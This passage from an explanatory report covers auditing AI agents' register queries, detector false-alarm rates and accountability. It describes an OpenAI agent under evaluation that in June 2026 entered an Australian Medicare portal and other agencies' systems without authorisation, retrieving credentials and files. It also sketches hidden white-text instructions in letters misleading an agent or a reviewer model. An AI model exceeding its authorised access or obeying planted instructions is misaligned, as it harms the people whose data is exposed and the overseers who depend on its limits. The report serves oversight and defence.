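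Statistical detection combines many features into one score. In 2011 Aziz Boxwala and colleagues trained models on 1,291 look-ups of health records that privacy officers had labelled as suspicious or appropriate. They tested the models on 58 other look-ups that separate investigations had found improper. The better model flagged 79% of them, while a simpler baseline flagged none. Because all 58 were improper, this test could not measure false alarms, and it left out any misuse that the hospital's investigators had never noticed.

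### Finding a reason for each look-up

A hospital's log records who viewed which patient's record, what they did and when, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. None of these fields gives the reason for the look-up. In 2011, Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre proposed "explanation-based auditing", which searches for the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database.

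The software looks for a chain of records that leads from the patient to the employee. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file. The software finds the kinds of chain that explain many look-ups and turns them into templates. Databases rarely list everyone involved in a patient's care, so the software also infers which employees work together from the files they open. A nurse's look-up can then count as explained if the patient has an appointment with a doctor in the nurse's group.

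Fabbri and LeFevre tested this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System and could explain over 94% of the roughly 4.5 million look-ups. In 2013 they added diagnoses, so that a patient's chemotherapy would explain a look-up by the cancer department. This doubled the number of explained "first" look-ups, in which an employee opens a particular patient's file for the first time. These are a harder test than repeat look-ups, which can be explained by assuming that the employee has the same reason as before. That assumption is usually right, but it would also excuse a curious employee's second look-up.

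Even if 94% of look-ups were explained, about 270,000 from that week would not be, far too many to read. An explained look-up may still be improper, since a nurse might look up a patient in her own department out of curiosity. Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests. *Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* used synthetic data because access data from real hospital systems was so scarce.

### Checking an agent's queries against its cases

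Most rules for reviewing human staff fail for an agent. A reviewer who searches for night-time activity or unusual speed will flag all 3,000 of the benefits agent's queries. The surname rule flags none of them because the agent has no family, but it is still useful when applied to the people who can instruct the agent, such as the contractor's technicians and the office's caseworkers.

The reviewer can also compare the agent's queries with its past activity. It normally sends about three queries per application, so a night with an average of five deserves a closer look, especially after a change of model. However, the number of queries will also vary for good reasons when an agent chooses its own.

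Explanation-based auditing, by contrast, becomes easier. Fabbri and LeFevre had to reconstruct the reason for each look-up, whereas the agent can be required to attach a case number and a delegation token. For each query, a program can check whether:

1. the grant was valid at that moment and covered the person and the data requested
2. the case was open at that moment
3. the application names the person as the applicant or a member of the household
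4. the housing rules call for this data about someone in that role

The program should start from the registers' entries, since the agent's own log may be incomplete. It also needs the history of each case, because an application that was open at 02:00 may have closed by the time of the review. For some of the queries on 12 March, the results would be:

| Query | Valid grant? | Open case? | Person in the case? | Result |
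|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's income, 01:13:49 | yes | yes | applicant | explained |
| Partner's income, 01:14:09 | yes | yes | partner | explained |
| Income of applicant 633, repeated at 02:10:21 | yes | yes | applicant | explained as a retry |
| Address of a woman, 03:42:07 | no, she is not on the approved list | yes | no | unexplained |
| Property of applicant 871, 04:15:50 | no token | yes | applicant | unexplained |

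An ordinary computer could check the whole night's log in seconds. An internal auditor outside the benefits department should run the check, because otherwise the department would be checking its own agent.

The four checks rely on the case file, which can contain false information. An applicant who wants to find a former partner could list her as a member of the household. The agent would then request her data, and the query would pass all four checks. The office can reduce this risk by accepting only household members whom the population register confirms at the applicant's address. Officials can also abuse the system by opening a false case. A query can be part of an organisation's normal work and still lack a legal basis, as with the bank statements that Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit obtained. The program also checks each query separately, so it does not detect inference attacks.

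### Thirty false alarms for every night's work

Suppose one in 10,000 of the agent's queries is improper, and a statistical detector catches 99% of improper queries but also flags 1% of proper ones. In one night of 3,000 queries, the office can expect:

improper queries: 3,000 × 0.0001 = 0.3

true alarms: 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.3

false alarms: 2,999.7 × 0.01 ≈ 30

Only about one alarm in 100 is therefore genuine. The detector misclassifies only a small share of queries, but proper queries outnumber improper ones so heavily that those flagged by mistake account for nearly all the alarms.

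At ten minutes each, the alarms would take five hours a night, or about 1,800 hours a year. A large municipality could afford that, since it is roughly one full-time job. Keeping the reviewer attentive would be harder. Someone who finds about two real problems a week among 210 false alarms may start closing alarms without reading them. At national scale, the hours alone would be unmanageable. With the 133 million queries a month that Estonia's X-Road has carried, the same detector would raise about 44,000 false alarms a day and occupy about 1,500 full-time reviewers.

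Catching more improper queries would barely help, because the detector already catches nearly all of them. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about one alarm in 12 genuine, even if the detector then caught only 90% of improper queries.

The check against cases and grants can help by removing most proper queries first. If it accounts for 2,940 of the 3,000, and every improper query is among the other 60, the detector needs to examine only those 60. It would then raise 0.6 false alarms and 0.3 true ones a night, so one alarm in three would be genuine. This estimate is optimistic because queries that fail the first check are likely to be unusual, so the detector would probably flag more of them by mistake. Some improper queries would also have passed the first check.

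An agent's improper queries may also be clustered, even if they average 0.3 a night. An official who looks up three neighbours makes three separate decisions, but a faulty agent may repeat the same mistake in every similar case. A new version that misreads one form could produce 110 improper queries, about a year's worth, in one night. The detector would then raise nearly 140 alarms instead of the usual 30. The reviewer should therefore monitor the nightly number of alarms as well as the individual alarms.

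### AI systems as reviewers

A language model could read each unexplained query together with the case file and draft a finding for a human reviewer. This might reduce ten minutes of work to one or two, but only if the model is reliable enough that the human doesn't have to repeat the whole search.

In the *Hearsay* experiment, two models looked for falsified agent logs. If they had the same error rates on the 60 unexplained queries, the more cautious model would raise three false alarms a night and miss half of the improper queries. The more suspicious one would raise 25 false alarms a night and miss about one improper query in seven. These are rough estimates because the models were looking for alterations in whole logs, and a reviewer with access to the case files has more evidence.

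An office can test its own reviewing model by planting improper queries in a copy of the log. If the model catches all 300 planted queries, its true miss rate for queries of that kind is probably below 1%. The planted queries should include some with convincing reasons, such as "address needed for housing application", since a misled agent would write queries like these. To measure false alarms, the office also needs a set of real queries that people have checked carefully. It should repeat both tests whenever the model changes.

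Using a model to review logs creates new risks. ASD's ACSC (2026), the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that poorly designed AI systems can open new ways to attack an organisation through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without adequate safeguards. A log reviewer could have all three problems. It needs access to thousands of case files, and it may read the same letter with instructions hidden in white text that misled the agent. If it can also suspend a grant, those instructions might cause it to stop an uncompromised agent or leave a compromised one running.

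Giving the model only structured fields, such as the case number, the person's role and the data requested, would remove most of this text. The model would lose evidence about why the agent acted, so it could pass difficult cases to a person who can read the documents.

### The Medicare portal breach of June 2026

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent got into an Australian government portal, and nobody documented the breach for almost two months. The agent was an internal model that OpenAI was training and evaluating, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. One of its tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model had trouble finding the information and took actions nobody had authorised.

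The portal was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs for the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other bodies. A model obtained configuration data and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey results from Victoria's health department. Agents also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the statistics they downloaded there appear to have been public. OpenAI says none of the four cases involved individual records.

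The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delay:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
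| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been informed | 92 |

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other incidents and found the breach. The evidence had existed since June, but OpenAI looked for it only after another breach had become public.

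OpenAI then waited another month to tell the Australian government. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company said it wanted to investigate and give a full account first. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Using a public inbox added little delay by comparison, since staff opened the email after about 36 hours. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have contacted a senior official directly, and the message took eight more days to reach the prime minister's office.

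The published timeline lists no alert from Services Australia's own systems before the email arrived. Two years earlier, *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (GovTech Review, 2024) reported that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had found the agency's arrangements for managing such incidents only "partly effective". Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations, according to the ANAO.

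An agency that relies on the agent operator's log also depends on how the operator interprets it. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a public statement on 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but for those 18 days the agency could have underestimated how many passwords or keys it needed to replace, and it would have needed its own records to check.

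Checking queries against cases and grants would not have helped here, because anyone can query a public statistics portal and the queries aren't tied to cases. The portal's operator needs a record of what the server itself did, and an alert when it does anything other than publish statistics.

### What Australia did next

In the first public announcement of the incident, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

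OpenAI also blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and now gives models stored copies of web pages. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and prompted an urgent staff review. This is weak evidence that the monitoring is reliable, because OpenAI already knew what the activity looked like. The company also gave no false alarm rate, and a system that monitors billions of runs could produce more false alarms than staff can review, even if it were very rarely wrong.

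The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the government's arrangements. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting duties for AI incidents, the obligations of AI companies, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly.

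These reporting duties do not exist yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that officials should consider reporting deadlines under the recommendations, which set no rule or start date. The government plans legislation for 2027, so a company that found a similar breach today would not face the planned penalties for reporting it late.

### If the log comes too late

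By the time an auditor finds the 03:42 query in the morning, the woman's address has already left the register. If someone planted the instruction to find her, even a perfect log will not protect her. Critics of relying on logs are right that some disclosures cannot be reversed. But a caseworker can still correct a wrong income figure before deciding on the application.

A rate limit restricts how many records someone can copy with a stolen key. The benefits agent averages 375 queries an hour, so the registers could set a limit of 450 without slowing it down much. A thief would then need about three months of continuous queries to copy the records of a million people, and staff reviewing the logs each night would very likely notice. But the limit wouldn't stop a thief from looking up one woman's address, because that takes only a single query.

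Checks before release can stop that query. The register can verify the grant and the list of approved people before it answers, and hold any query that fails these checks until a caseworker arrives. Checking whether the case is still open requires a connection to the office's case system, so the agent's work would stop if that connection failed.

Only clear rules are suitable for blocking queries. If the register used the statistical detector to block them, it would hold 30 proper queries a night and could delay up to 3% of the office's applications. A register could more strictly protect the data that does most harm if it leaks. For example, it could require a caseworker to approve every query for a hidden address, even one that passes every automatic check.

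The office or the register can also suspend the agent's grant during the night. Suspending it after every alarm would stop the agent about every 16 minutes. If suspension required five alarms within a fixed ten-minute period, random false alarms would trigger one only about once in seven or eight weeks. A faulty agent that sent only improper queries would usually be suspended within a minute. The rule would again fail to prevent disclosure of the woman's address, because one improper query rarely coincides with four other alarms.

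These measures reduce the need for later review, but they also depend on it. A check before release can apply only rules that someone has already thought of, and it cannot detect a pattern that takes weeks to develop. An auditor who finds that applicants have been listing former partners as household members can add a check for that. Prompt review also lets the office warn the woman the next morning, when she may still have time to protect herself, rather than after 54 days, when a warning would help her much less.

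### Who answers for an improper query

Since nobody can punish the agent itself, an investigation has to establish which person or organisation could have prevented the query. For the benefits agent, the result depends on the cause:

| Finding | Who answers | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker told the agent to look up a neighbour | the caseworker | disciplinary action, possibly prosecution |
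| An applicant hid an instruction in a letter | the applicant, and the contractor if it omitted agreed safeguards | prosecution, contract penalty |
| The grant allowed data that the task did not require | the benefits office | order or fine from the data protection authority |
| The contractor changed the model without testing it | the contractor | contract penalty or loss of the contract |
| The register kept answering after it learned that the grant had ended | the register holder | order or fine from the data protection authority |

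The woman can complain without first resolving this question. As the controller under the GDPR, the office remains answerable to her even when the contractor caused the error, and it can then try to recover compensation from the contractor. Fines are less certain, because EU countries may exempt public bodies from them. Where they do, suspending the agent may be the more effective sanction, since the office's caseworkers would have to do its work by hand.

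Criminal law is harder to apply when nobody intended the query, because unauthorised access offences usually require that a person knew the access was not allowed. Several Australian experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When a reporter asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* treats such incidents as a new category of cyber risk and examines how existing criminal and privacy laws may apply to them.

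Australia's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone had wanted the agent to break in. In the benefits office, the developer may know nothing about the agent's grant, its access to the registers or the letters it reads, because the contractor or the office controls these. A similar duty for agent operators would therefore suit registers better.

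Courts would then have to decide which steps are reasonable. A contractor that kept a complete log but never read it would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps. The office's contract can make this clearer by specifying who reads the alarms, how soon they must respond, and who may suspend the agent overnight.
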